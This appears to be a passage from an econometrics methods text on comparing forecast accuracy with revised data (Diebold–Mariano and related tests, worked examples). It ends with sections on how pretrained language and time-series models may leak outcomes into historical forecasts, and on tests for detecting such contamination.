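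Forecasting an observed series is the only one of these tests with a published outcome, but it takes the most work. The evaluator has to re-estimate the history of the gap at every forecast origin, because the forecasting equation needs past gaps as they looked on that date. For their 2004 study, Orphanides and van Norden estimated 139 complete histories for a model covering 1969 to 2003. The result also depends on both the gap estimate and the forecasting equation. A good estimate can fail the test because inflation has stopped responding to the gap, so a failure shows that the estimate did not help to forecast inflation, but does not show that it was wrong.

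## Testing whether one forecast is better than another

In Orphanides and van Norden's real-time comparison, inflation forecasts that used output growth had smaller errors than forecasts based on past inflation alone. A few unusual quarters can produce such a gap by chance. The standard check is the test in Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1994).

### The Diebold–Mariano test

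For each period, the researcher subtracts one forecast's squared error from the other's:

$$d_t=e_{1,t}^2-e_{2,t}^2$$

A positive value means that forecast 2 was closer. The average of these differences, $\bar d$, is the gap between the two mean squared errors, and the test divides it by its standard error:

$$DM=\frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{S/P}},\qquad S=\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\gamma_j$$

Here P is the number of forecasts and h is the horizon in periods. The long-run variance S combines the variance of d, γ₀, with the covariances γⱼ between d and its value j periods earlier. The covariances matter because the periods being forecast overlap. Two year-ahead forecasts made in successive quarters have three quarters in common, so a single surprise can cause errors in both. If the forecasts are equally accurate and P is large, DM falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

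The invented errors below are for eight forecasts made one quarter ahead.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of forecast 1 | 1.0 | −1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Error of forecast 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.3 |
| d | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.60 | −1.04 | 0.65 | 1.08 | −0.39 | 0.91 |

The average of d is 0.375 and its variance is 0.455, so

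$$DM=\frac{0.375}{\sqrt{0.455/8}}\approx1.57$$

Forecast 2 has an RMSFE 22 percent lower than forecast 1, but the difference is not significant. The normal distribution is also too generous with so few forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction in 1997 that multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

and compares the result with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example this lowers the statistic to 1.47 and raises the threshold from 1.96 to 2.36.

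At longer horizons, the long-run variance becomes hard to estimate. Suppose the same eight errors came from forecasts made two quarters ahead. The formula now includes γ₁, which is −0.178, so S falls from 0.455 to 0.099 and the statistic rises to 3.36. The small-sample correction lowers it to 2.73, which is still significant. A slightly more negative covariance would have made S negative and the statistic impossible to calculate. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this happens often in samples of realistic size. One remedy is to give the covariances less weight, which guarantees a positive estimate. Halving the weight on γ₁ gives a statistic of 2.01 before the small-sample correction.

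*The Accuracy of the Survey of Professional Forecasters for the Euro Area* (Profumo, 2018) compared the ECB's survey with a random walk and two autoregressions, using 35 quarterly surveys from 2002 to 2010 and four data releases as outcomes. The survey did not appear to beat the simple models, and the choice of release generally made little difference. However, 35 quarterly surveys contain fewer than nine non-overlapping one-year forecasts and fewer than two non-overlapping five-year ones. Profumo used critical values designed for small samples, which reduce false rejections but do not make up for the limited information in the sample.

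### Why revisions disturb the test

The formula for S treats the forecasts as given, although the researcher has usually estimated the coefficients behind them. Without data revisions, this rarely matters when the researcher estimates the model by least squares and scores it by squared error. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize the mean squared error, and near that minimum a small error in the coefficients has almost no effect on the mean squared error.

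Noisy first releases remove this protection. In the autoregression used earlier to compare estimation methods, the coefficient on revised data was 0.8, but the best coefficient for a noisy first release was 0.64. With a coefficient b, the mean squared error is

$$1-1.6b+b^2\ \text{ on revised data},\qquad 1-1.6b+1.25b^2\ \text{ on first releases}$$

If the researcher estimates 0.85 instead of 0.8, the mean squared error rises by 0.0025 on revised data and by 0.023, nine times as much, on first releases. An estimate of 0.75 would lower the error on first releases by 0.017. The autoregression is the correct model of the revised series, yet its real-time errors are correlated with its predictor, because noise that makes the first release too high also makes the forecast too high. Estimation error in the coefficients therefore adds to the variation in $\bar d$, and the ordinary standard error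 omits this addition.

Clark and McCracken (2007), in *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, a draft of their 2009 journal article, worked out how to include it. They consider linear models that the researcher re-estimates by least squares on each new vintage, using a sample that grows over time. They assume that agencies revise each figure for a limited number of periods and that the average size and variability of the revisions stay constant. They also require every outcome to come from a vintage with the same delay. These assumptions rule out benchmark revisions and scoring against the latest available data.

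For two models that do not contain each other, the corrected long-run variance is

$$\Omega=S_{dd}+2\left[1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}\right]\left(FBS_{dh}+FBS_{hh}BF'\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary long-run variance. The term with S_hh is the variation from estimating the coefficients. The term with S_dh accounts for correlation between the estimation errors and the differences d, and it can be negative. F measures how strongly the gap in mean squared error responds to small changes in the coefficients, and it is zero when the real-time errors are uncorrelated with the predictors. B is the inverse of the matrix of the predictors' average squares and cross-products.

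The ratio π is the number of forecasts divided by the number of observations available for the first estimate. The factor that multiplies the correction is 0.18 when π is 0.2, 0.61 when π is 1, and 0.90 when π is 2. The correction is therefore small when the estimation sample is long and the test period is short, unless F is large.

The ordinary test remains valid in large samples if revisions are pure news. It also remains valid if agencies never revise the predictors and one of the following holds:

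- Agencies never revise the target either.
- Revisions to the target are unrelated to the predictors.
- The researcher scores against fully revised values.
- The researcher estimates and scores on the same release, as in real-time-vintage estimation.

Interest rates and share prices meet the condition on predictors, but output and employment do not. Profumo used the ordinary theory, arguing that revisions are mostly news and citing evidence on US output. Euro-area revisions may behave differently, so the assumption needed testing on euro-area data.

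### How often the tests give a false alarm

Clark and McCracken checked the correction on artificial data in which two models were equally accurate, so any significant difference the test found was a mistake. They first estimated the models on 80 observations and, when the data contained revisions, scored the forecasts against first releases. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples in which the test found a significant difference, which would be 5 for a perfect test.

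| Revisions | Standard error | One period ahead, 20 forecasts | One period ahead, 160 forecasts | Four periods ahead, 20 forecasts | Four periods ahead, 160 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News only | Ordinary | 10 | 6 | 22 | 6 |
| News only | Corrected | 8 | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| News and noise of realistic size | Ordinary | 9 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| News and noise of realistic size | Corrected | 8 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
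| Very large noise | Ordinary | 11 | 12 | 23 | 8 |
| Very large noise | Corrected | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 |

Small samples caused more false rejections than revisions did. With 20 forecasts made four periods ahead, the ordinary test rejected a true null hypothesis more than a fifth of the time, even when revisions were pure news and the theory required no correction. Revisions had a clear effect of their own only when the noise was very large, with revisions to the predictors varying more than the predictors themselves.

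Noise also makes real differences harder to detect. The researchers gave one model a much better predictor and compared the models over samples of 40 one-period forecasts. The ordinary test detected the difference in 75 percent of samples when revisions were pure news, but in only 33 percent with realistic noise. When the noise was very large, the model with the better predictor had the larger expected error, because it gave more weight to figures that were mostly noise.

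### When one model contains the other

Many studies compare an autoregression with the same autoregression plus a new indicator. Economists call such models nested, because setting the indicator's coefficient to zero turns the larger model into the smaller one. If the indicator is useless, the larger model will usually forecast slightly worse, since it has to estimate a coefficient whose true value is zero. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, propose adjusting the comparison for this noise. With forecasts f₁ from the smaller model and f₂ from the larger one, the adjusted difference is

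$$e_1^2-e_2^2+(f_1-f_2)^2$$

Suppose the smaller model forecasts 2.0, the larger one forecasts 2.6, and the outcome is 2.2. The ordinary difference in squared errors is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, which favors the smaller model. The adjusted difference adds the squared gap between the two forecasts, giving −0.12 + 0.36 = 0.24. This counts as evidence for the indicator, because the larger model moved the forecast in the right direction but too far.

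The adjusted test therefore checks whether the indicator has any predictive value, but a forecaster may only want to know which estimated model is more accurate. For that purpose, Clark recommends a bootstrap on the software page for Estima's *DMARIANO*. The bootstrap simulates the test many times to find its critical values. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test is simpler and is conservative at short horizons, so if it favors the larger model, the improvement is probably real.

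Predictable data revisions change the theory of these tests much more when one model nests the other. As the sample grows, the ordinary statistic moves further from zero, in either direction, so a one-sided test wrongly favors the larger model up to half the time. Clark and McCracken derive a corrected variance that makes the statistic normally distributed in most cases. In one extreme simulation, first releases were on average one standard deviation of the series too low. A version of the ordinary test with critical values designed for nested models gave false alarms in 27 percent of samples with 10 forecasts and 49 percent with 400, while the corrected test gave them in 6 percent at both sizes. With revisions of realistic size, the correction helped little. The ordinary version gave false alarms in 4 to 10 percent of samples and the corrected test in 2 to 9 percent.

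Two nested models can also be equally accurate when the indicator has predictive power. Suppose a rise of 1 point in the indicator adds 0.4 point to the revised target but only 0.2 to the first release. A model estimated on revised data adds 0.4 to its forecast and overshoots the first release by 0.2, while the model without the indicator undershoots it by 0.2. Testing for equal accuracy in this case requires the variance formula for models that are not nested. A researcher who cannot tell whether two models would become identical under the hypothesis of equal accuracy can use the tests in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024).

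### Output growth or the output gap as a predictor of inflation

Clark and McCracken applied their tests to real-time forecasts of US inflation, measured by the GDP price index, for 1970–2003. One model used past inflation and GDP growth, and the other used past inflation and an HP-filtered output gap. The table covers one-year-ahead forecasts for 1985–2003. A statistic beyond ±1.645 is significant at the 10 percent level.

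| Delay before the outcome's vintage | Mean squared error, growth | Mean squared error, gap | Ordinary statistic | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.665 | 0.937 | −1.88 | −1.19 |
| 2 quarters | 0.655 | 0.924 | −1.77 | −1.16 |
| 5 quarters | 0.604 | 0.851 | −1.73 | −1.11 |
| 13 quarters | 0.614 | 0.870 | −2.02 | −1.12 |

The growth model's mean squared error was almost 30 percent lower whichever outcome they used, and the difference was significant every time under the ordinary test. Across all their periods, horizons and outcomes, the difference was significant in 6 of 24 comparisons under the ordinary test and in none under the corrected test. Orphanides and van Norden's advice to use growth instead of the gap may still be right, but these data are not enough to show whether it is.

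The nested comparison, between the growth model and an autoregression, gave the opposite pattern. For year-ahead forecasts over 1970–2003, scored against the first available outcome, adding growth cut the mean squared error by 26 percent. The correction raised the statistic from 1.67 to 5.03. The corrected value calls for caution because all the nested simulations used forecasts one period ahead, where overlap is not a problem. Most of the gain came before 1985, and over 1985–2003 adding growth cut the mean squared error by only 4 percent.

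According to the corrected test, growth helped to predict the outcome one quarter ahead over 1970–2003 when the outcome was measured by the first available figure, but not when it was measured by any of the three later ones.

### Carrying out a comparison

1. Choose the outcome rule, the horizon, the sample and the measure of error before calculating any errors.
2. Use the same forecast origins and vintages for every model. If one model cannot produce a forecast for a quarter, drop that quarter for all of them.
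3. Choose the test from the table below.
4. Repeat the test with a second outcome rule and report both results, even if they disagree.
5. Count every comparison, including those left out of the final paper. If 12 equally good models each face a benchmark in independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 percent. Dividing the level by the number of tests, here to about 0.4 percent, is a simple and strict remedy.

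| Comparison | Test |
|---|---|
| Two models with different predictors | Diebold–Mariano with the small-sample correction; also Clark and McCracken's variance if early data are noisy |
| A survey and a model | Diebold–Mariano with the small-sample correction |
| Does an added indicator have any predictive value? | Clark and West's adjustment; also Clark and McCracken's nested test if early data are noisy |
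| Is the larger model more accurate as estimated? | A bootstrap, or the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test at short horizons |
| Models that may turn out to be identical | Corradi and colleagues' test |

### What a quarterly sample can detect

A difference is significant at the 5 percent level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of that, the true difference must be larger still, at about 2.8 standard errors. If the errors of two forecasts are normal and about equally large, and have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of $\bar d$ as a share of the mean squared error is roughly

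$$2\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{P}}$$

Multiplying this by 2.8 gives the smallest percentage difference in mean squared error that a test would usually detect. The next table shows these differences, assuming the forecasts do not overlap.

| Number of forecasts | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Over 100 | 75 | 39 |
| 40 | 77 | 53 | 28 |
| 80 | 54 | 38 | 20 |
| 160 | 38 | 27 | 14 |

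Ten years of quarterly forecasts are therefore enough to confirm only large differences in accuracy, even between models that make nearly the same errors. Clements and Galvão reported that real-time-vintage estimation reduced the mean squared error of autoregressions by about 4 to 8 percent, which is too small a gain to detect even with 40 years of data.

Overlap between forecast periods makes differences in accuracy even harder to detect. Clark and McCracken's corrected standard errors imply that a test on their 136 one-quarter forecasts could usually detect a difference of about 24 percent. For forecasts one year ahead, the difference would have to be 55 percent over the full period and 68 percent over 1985–2003, which contains only 19 non-overlapping years. Adding monthly forecast origins would help much less than the larger number of forecasts suggests, because neighboring forecasts would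 overlap even more.

### Comparing a model with itself on revised data

An evaluator can also test whether a model forecasts worse in real time than with revised data. Here d is the model's squared real-time error minus its squared error with revised data. Both errors need to be measured against the same outcome, but they were not in one of Stark and Croushore's inflation comparisons.

The two series of errors are usually highly correlated, which makes small differences easier to detect. But in quarters with few revisions the forecasts are almost identical and d is close to zero, so the result can depend on a few quarters with large revisions. The normal distribution then approximates the test statistic poorly, and listing d by quarter is a useful check. Clark and McCracken's correction doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that both models use the same vintages. The test should be two-sided,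 since revised data sometimes make forecasts worse.

A test may find no significant difference in accuracy between forecasts made with real-time and revised data even when one exists, especially if the sample is short. The insignificant gaps in Agyekum and Obese's study, for example, are based on only about 17 non-overlapping years.

A confidence interval is more informative than a finding of "not significant". Clark and McCracken compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts from a growth model and an output gap model. Their mean squared errors from 1970 to 2003 were almost equal, at 2.164 and 2.181 respectively. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.39 to 0.35, so the growth model's mean squared error could be anywhere from 18 percent lower to 16 percent higher.

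To claim that two forecasts are equally accurate, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Suppose the limit is 10 percent of the mean squared error and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.95. Even if the measured difference were exactly zero, the evaluator would need about 150 quarterly forecasts, or more than 37 years of data.

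## Pretrained models that may already have seen the outcomes

A Diebold–Mariano test compares the errors of two forecasts, but it cannot detect whether one model's training data included the outcomes. With the models discussed so far, a researcher can prevent this by re-estimating the model on the vintage available at each forecast origin. But the developer of a pretrained model has already fixed its coefficients, called weights, by training it on a very large collection of data. Large language models such as GPT-4 are trained on text, and time-series foundation models such as Amazon's Chronos-2 on numerical series. If a researcher uses one of these models in 2026 to forecast inflation in 2021, its training data may include the inflation rate for 2021.

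### Two leaks that a correct vintage leaves open

Carriero and colleagues distinguish two ways later information can get into a model's weights. In an outcome leak, the training data include the values the model has to forecast. In a revision leak, they include revised values for earlier periods, for which forecasters at the time had only preliminary figures.

In the invented growth table from the first section, a forecaster in August had figures of 2.4 and 1.0 percent for the first two quarters and wanted to predict the third. A model trained the following spring may have learned the third-quarter figure of 3.0 percent, which is an outcome leak. It may also have learned the revised figures for the first two quarters, 1.5 and 1.2 percent, which is a revision leak. Giving the model the August vintage removes neither leak because, as Ahmed points out, correct inputs cannot erase what the weights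 already contain.

An outcome leak is usually more serious than a revision leak, since the model can reproduce the answer without forecasting. A revision leak gives the model a more accurate starting point, as a pseudo out-of-sample test does. Preventing one leak does not prevent the other. If a developer trains a model on data downloaded today but cut off after the second quarter, the training data excludes the outcomes but still includes the revisions. Training only on material published by August prevents both leaks.

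Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, explain why accuracy during the training period says so little about skill. Let x be the information available at forecast origin t, and let θ(t) be the weights that the same training would have produced from data up to t. The researcher wants the first of these forecasts but gets the second:

$$f\big(x,\theta(t)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f\big(x,\theta(T)\big),\quad T>t$$

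T is the date when the training data actually end. θ(T) may forecast accurately because it has skill or because it has stored the outcome. It may also forecast inaccurately despite having stored the outcome, if it is imitating a forecaster who didn't know it, so a poor forecast doesn't establish a lack of skill. Retraining a model to "forget" later data doesn't solve the problem, because the researcher can't tell whether the training removed the information or only kept it out of the model's output.

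### How much past data the models reproduce

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for values of economic and financial series, giving it only the series name and the date. For dates before October 2023, when the model's training data end, GPT-4o reproduced some closing values of the S&P 500 share index exactly and gave unemployment rates accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

Many studies try to prevent such recall by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in each quarter would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right for 97.6 percent of the quarters before this artificial cutoff and 98.0 percent of those after it. For quarters after its training data ended, it was right only 40 percent of the time, though this figure is imprecise because there were few such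 quarters. The near-perfect score after 2010 shows that the instruction did not work.

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found less accurate recall in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose training data end in April 2024. They averaged ten answers for each quarter. For the 2010s, the root mean squared error was 0.07 percentage point for unemployment and 0.15 for consumer price inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. The answers followed the business cycle in output but missed many of the quarterly swings.

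The GDP answers also contain direct evidence of a revision leak. Crane and colleagues asked the model for the first release of each quarter's growth and, separately, for the fully revised figure, then calculated which weighted average of the two published figures best matched its answers for 1980–2019.

| Figure requested | Weight on first release | Weight on revised figure |
|---|---|---|
| First release | 0.66 | 0.34 |
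| Fully revised | 0.41 | 0.59 |

If a quarter's growth was first published as 2.0 percent and later revised to 1.5, a language model asked for the first release would give about 1.8. A model told to imitate a forecaster of the time may therefore start from figures that already include about a third of the later revision.

Crane and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers reflected information from later quarters. They asked it for the first release of GDP growth in a given quarter, told it to use no later data, and checked whether its errors were related to the next quarter's surprise, defined as published growth minus the median prediction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For 1990–2024 without 2020, a positive surprise of 1 point in the next quarter was associated with an answer about 0.16 point higher for the current quarter. The relationship appeared only after they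 controlled for current and past growth and for the survey's prediction, and it was absent over 1960–2024 as a whole. They call the evidence preliminary.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also misjudged which figures were available on a given day, so it would have reproduced the ragged edge incorrectly. For every day in a 60-week period from January 1, 2014, Crane and colleagues asked it to name the latest published month of each of 13 monthly indicators. On 20.2 percent of the days, more than half of the answers for at least one indicator named a month that was still unpublished. For example, the model placed the release of the December 2014 employment report too early, because the report came out on January 9, later than usual. Asking for the most likely month even when the model was unsure improved the answers for construction spending but made them worse for consumer prices. An evaluator should therefore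 supply the vintage instead of relying on the model to infer it.

### Simulated and live forecasts of inflation

Faria e Castro and Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, used Google's PaLM to produce inflation forecasts for 2019–2023. These had lower mean squared errors than the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. But the forecasts were in-sample, so we can't tell whether the lower errors reflect forecasting skill or recall of the outcomes.

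Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, compared simulated forecasts with live ones from the same model, GPT-4 Turbo. Every hour from May 13, 2024, to June 30, 2025, they asked it for year-over-year consumer price inflation in the current month and the next 12 months. In October 2025 they used almost the same prompt for dates from January 2019 to April 2024, with an instruction to use no information from after each date. They averaged the answers for each month and compared the nowcasts with those of the Cleveland Fed. The table shows RMSFEs in percentage points, calculated from their mean squared errors.

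| Period | GPT-4 Turbo | Cleveland Fed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, January 2019–April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| Simulated, May 2023–April 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| Live, May 2024–June 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 2.7 |

The sample is split at April 2023, when the model's training data ended according to OpenAI's original announcement. GPT-4 Turbo's error was smaller in the live period than in the simulated ones, but only because inflation had become steadier. The Cleveland Fed's error fell much more. GPT-4 Turbo got the direction of the monthly change wrong 24 percent of the time in the first period and 54 percent in the live one, compared with 18 and 15 percent for the Cleveland Fed.

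In the live period, GPT-4 Turbo's longer forecasts were nearly useless. It predicted almost the same path for the following year no matter which month it forecast from. In the simulated tests, its forecasts had responded to events, and some reflected events that happened after the forecast origin. With a forecast origin of May 2021, 17.5 percent of the answers put inflation in May 2022 at 8.6 percent, close to the actual rate of 8.53 percent, even though inflation had not exceeded 5 percent in the ten years before the forecast origin.

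The gap between the simulated and live results reflects missing data as well as leakage. GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and the prompt contained no data, so in the live test it lacked recent inflation figures that any forecaster would have had. When Alam and colleagues added the top ten search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but did not necessarily become more accurate. A cleaner experiment would give the model the same real-time data in both periods.

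Developers have since replaced PaLM, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these results do not show how well current models forecast. In the live test by Zhao and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 with web search tied with professional economists on the main score. But better models do not make simulated tests safer, because their training data run later and so cover more of any historical test period. *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, found that later GPT models produced higher inflation perceptions, which made them unsuitable for simulating survey answers from an earlier period.

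### Detecting contamination

The simplest check is to give a model a date and ask for the value. If the model answers correctly and the value would be hard to guess, this shows that the weights contain it. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that they don't, because another prompt might retrieve the value.

*Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) shows that a language model can do better than random guessing on a question with two possible answers even when it cannot have seen the outcome, so the usual allowance for lucky guesses is too small. The study asked models whether the first release of US GDP growth was above or below 2 percent in each of 100 quarters. It scored the answers by the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter would rank above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should score 0.5. A model trained only on text from before 2012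 scored 0.64, and it still scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 to 2024, whose outcomes it could not have seen. It probably benefited from general associations between dates and growth.

Pretrained models should therefore be compared with models whose training data cannot include the outcome. Six of seven ordinary models, all released in 2024, scored significantly higher than a reference model of this kind. The test could show that they held information about which years had strong growth, but it had too little data to show whether they held the figures for individual quarters.

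A model that has memorized an outcome may not use it in a forecast. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) test for this with company data in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. They give Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell, with "unknown" as a third option. The recall score, L, is the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down". For Kodak on July 29, 2020, the day after news of a large government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. Average recall scores fell almost to zero for dates after the training data ended in December 2023.

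They then ask the model for a forecast f based on a news headline, and estimate

$$y=a+bf+cL+d\,(f\times L)+e$$

where y is the actual return. A positive d means that the forecasts work better where recall is stronger, which suggests that stored outcomes are improving them. In their data, raising L by one standard deviation increased the effect of the forecast by about 32 percent, and the interaction disappeared in 2024. The method needs many observations with different recall scores. Thousands of companies provide these, but US GDP provides only four a year.

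*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) proposes a check for macroeconomic forecasts that does not require outcome data. One prompt gives the date as May 15, 2005, supplies the latest interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and tells the model to ignore everything else it has learned about the world after May 15, 2002. A second prompt contains the same numbers and cutoff but gives the date as February 15, 2030. If the model uses nothing after the cutoff except the supplied numbers, changing the date should not change its forecasts.

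They collected 100 answers to each prompt, for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025 and three variables, and compared the two distributions. Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, all leading open-weight models in 2025, failed for every variable. The differences were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the statistics of November 2008, all three models forecast lower values for the real date than for 2030, mostly because they treated the same numbers as the start of a recession when the prompt gave the real date.

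A failure shows that the cutoff instruction did not work, but it does not prove that the outcome leaked into the forecast. A forecaster in November 2008 also knew about the financial crisis, and most of the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read did not mention anything after the forecast date. In one that did, Qwen3 was asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were August 2008, and it described the collapse in oil prices that came later in 2008.

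A model could also fail simply because it treats certain dates differently. Qwen3's GDP forecasts varied with the month of the fake date, although forecasts with real and fake dates still differed clearly when the months matched. Passing is not conclusive either, because the same leaked information could affect both sets of answers.

A second version of the test sets the cutoff to the real forecast date to check for what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. The weights may contain speeches, policy debates and news from around past forecast dates, but none from after the model's release. A test on past dates can therefore overstate future accuracy even if the model uses nothing from after the forecast origin. The three models failed this version too, but unless a model has passed the first version, either context bias or an outcome leak could explain its failure.

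Two other methods are less useful. Membership scores estimate whether a text was in the training data from how predictable its words are to the model. Arunkumar and colleagues found that these scores mostly reflected the period and type of a document. Comparing forecast errors directly has little statistical power at the available sample sizes. Arunkumar and colleagues used language models to read Federal Reserve statements and minutes, added the results to a GDP nowcasting model, and compared language models that could have seen the outcomes with ones that could not. The RMSFE differed by a few percent between the two groups, but with 50 quarters the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was 8.8 to 13.1 percent. The nowcasting model also did no better than the average of past growth, so the experiment provides little evidence about leaks in a more accurate system.

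### Scoring later outcomes and training on dated text

The safest evaluation of a pretrained model uses only forecasts made after its release, for outcomes that nobody had yet published. This rules out both leaks, as long as the developer doesn't update the model during the test. The evaluator should save each prompt and answer with the exact model version and the time.

A developer's stated training cutoff is a less reliable starting point for an evaluation than the model's release date. OpenAI has given two cutoffs for GPT-4 Turbo, April 2023 and December 2023. OLMo-2 is an open model whose training text researchers can search, and Arunkumar and colleagues found that its Federal Reserve documents stop in November 2022, a year before the stated cutoff. Coverage can also decline gradually. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall errors roughly doubled for most series in the year before its cutoff.

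The main drawback of testing a model only on data from after its training cutoff is the short sample. Alam and colleagues collected more than a year of hourly answers, but these covered only 14 monthly inflation figures. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a small sample is not enough to distinguish a skilled model from one that relied on memorized outcomes. They therefore object when researchers use a short period after the cutoff to support results from a long period before it.

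Hiding names and dates from the model allows longer tests, but the model may work them out. Researchers removed all names, numbers, places and dates from a furniture company's earnings call, and GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year. Economic data may be even easier to identify, since US GDP has fallen at an annual rate of about 33 percent in only one quarter on record.

Another approach is to train a series of language models on dated text. ChronoGPT has a version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024, so an evaluator can use the 2007 version for forecasts made in 2008. This prevents both leaks if the texts are dated correctly. But a web page posted in 2007 and edited in 2010 could bring later information into the 2007 version. ChronoGPT is also small, with about 1.55 billion weights, and a newer dated model cited by Gao and colleagues has 4 billion. Results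 for such models do not show how accurate a much larger commercial model would have been.

### MACROCAST

Carriero and colleagues apply the same principle to numerical data. Their model, MACROCAST, has only about one million weights, compared with 120 million for Chronos-2, so they can retrain it for every vintage. Training has two stages:

1. **Pretraining on artificial series.** The model learns to continue about ten million simulated series with trends, cycles, sudden breaks, outliers and changing volatility. This takes about 28 hours on one graphics processor, and the series contain no economic data.
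2. **Tuning on one vintage.** At each forecast origin, Carriero and colleagues estimate a factor model, several Bayesian VARs and separate autoregressions on that month's vintage of FRED-MD. They use these to simulate new datasets, and add others made by reshuffling blocks of months from the vintage itself. The result is 2,100 artificial histories of 400 months each. Tuning on them takes about nine minutes, and the whole update takes less than 45.

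The simulation in the second stage only makes the sample larger. The protection against leaks comes from estimating the simulating models on the vintage.

The evaluation of MACROCAST covered 123 US series, with monthly vintages from August 1999 to December 2024. Each forecast used the vintage available at the time and was scored against the value published about six months after the target month, to avoid both the noisiest early figures and the effect of much later revisions. The evaluation excluded forecasts for January to June 2020. The table shows each model's RMSFE divided by that of an AR(1), using the median across the 123 series. Month 0 is a nowcast.

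| Model | 0 months | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST beat the autoregression for 86 percent of the series at the one-month horizon and about 75 percent at 12 months, but most of the gains were small. The improvement was significant at the 10 percent level for more than half of the series at horizons of zero and one month, and for fewer than half at longer horizons. Among the headline series, the gains were largest for payroll employment, whose RMSFE was 25 percent below the autoregression's at one month and 10 percent below at 12 months.

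The advantage also depended on the period. MACROCAST did best around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Its forecasts of the Federal Reserve's policy rate were much better than the autoregression's when the Fed cut rates in 2008–2009, but much worse when it raised them in 2022–2023.

The comparison with Chronos-2 is hard to interpret. Chronos-2 came out in 2025, after the last forecast in the test, so its training data could have included any of the outcomes, though nobody has shown that they did. If they did, MACROCAST matched a model with an unfair advantage. But MACROCAST also had an advantage, because Carriero and colleagues tuned it on macroeconomic data at every forecast origin and used Chronos-2 as released. They cite two studies in which tuning large models on such data brought little or no improvement, so this advantage may have been small.

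Chronos-2 forecast housing far better than MACROCAST did. Twelve months ahead, its median RMSFE was 24 percent below the autoregression's, compared with 8 percent for MACROCAST. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's larger training collection may explain part of the difference. The collection may have contained the outcomes being forecast, or the model may have learned more from it about how slow-moving series return to normal. Forecasts made after the release of Chronos-2 would help distinguish between these explanations.

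Carriero and colleagues say that their training rules out both leaks entirely, which is fair for the data but not for every design choice. They acknowledge that they took the transformation for each series and the basis for their list of exclusions from earlier work on revised data. The people who designed the artificial series also knew about the financial crisis and the pandemic, and may have included sudden breaks and outliers partly for that reason.

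The test also doesn't measure how much a revision leak would have improved the forecasts. One could measure this by tuning a second version of MACROCAST on latest-available data cut off at each forecast origin and comparing it with the original. Tuning takes less than 45 minutes per origin, so about 300 origins would take under ten days on one processor.
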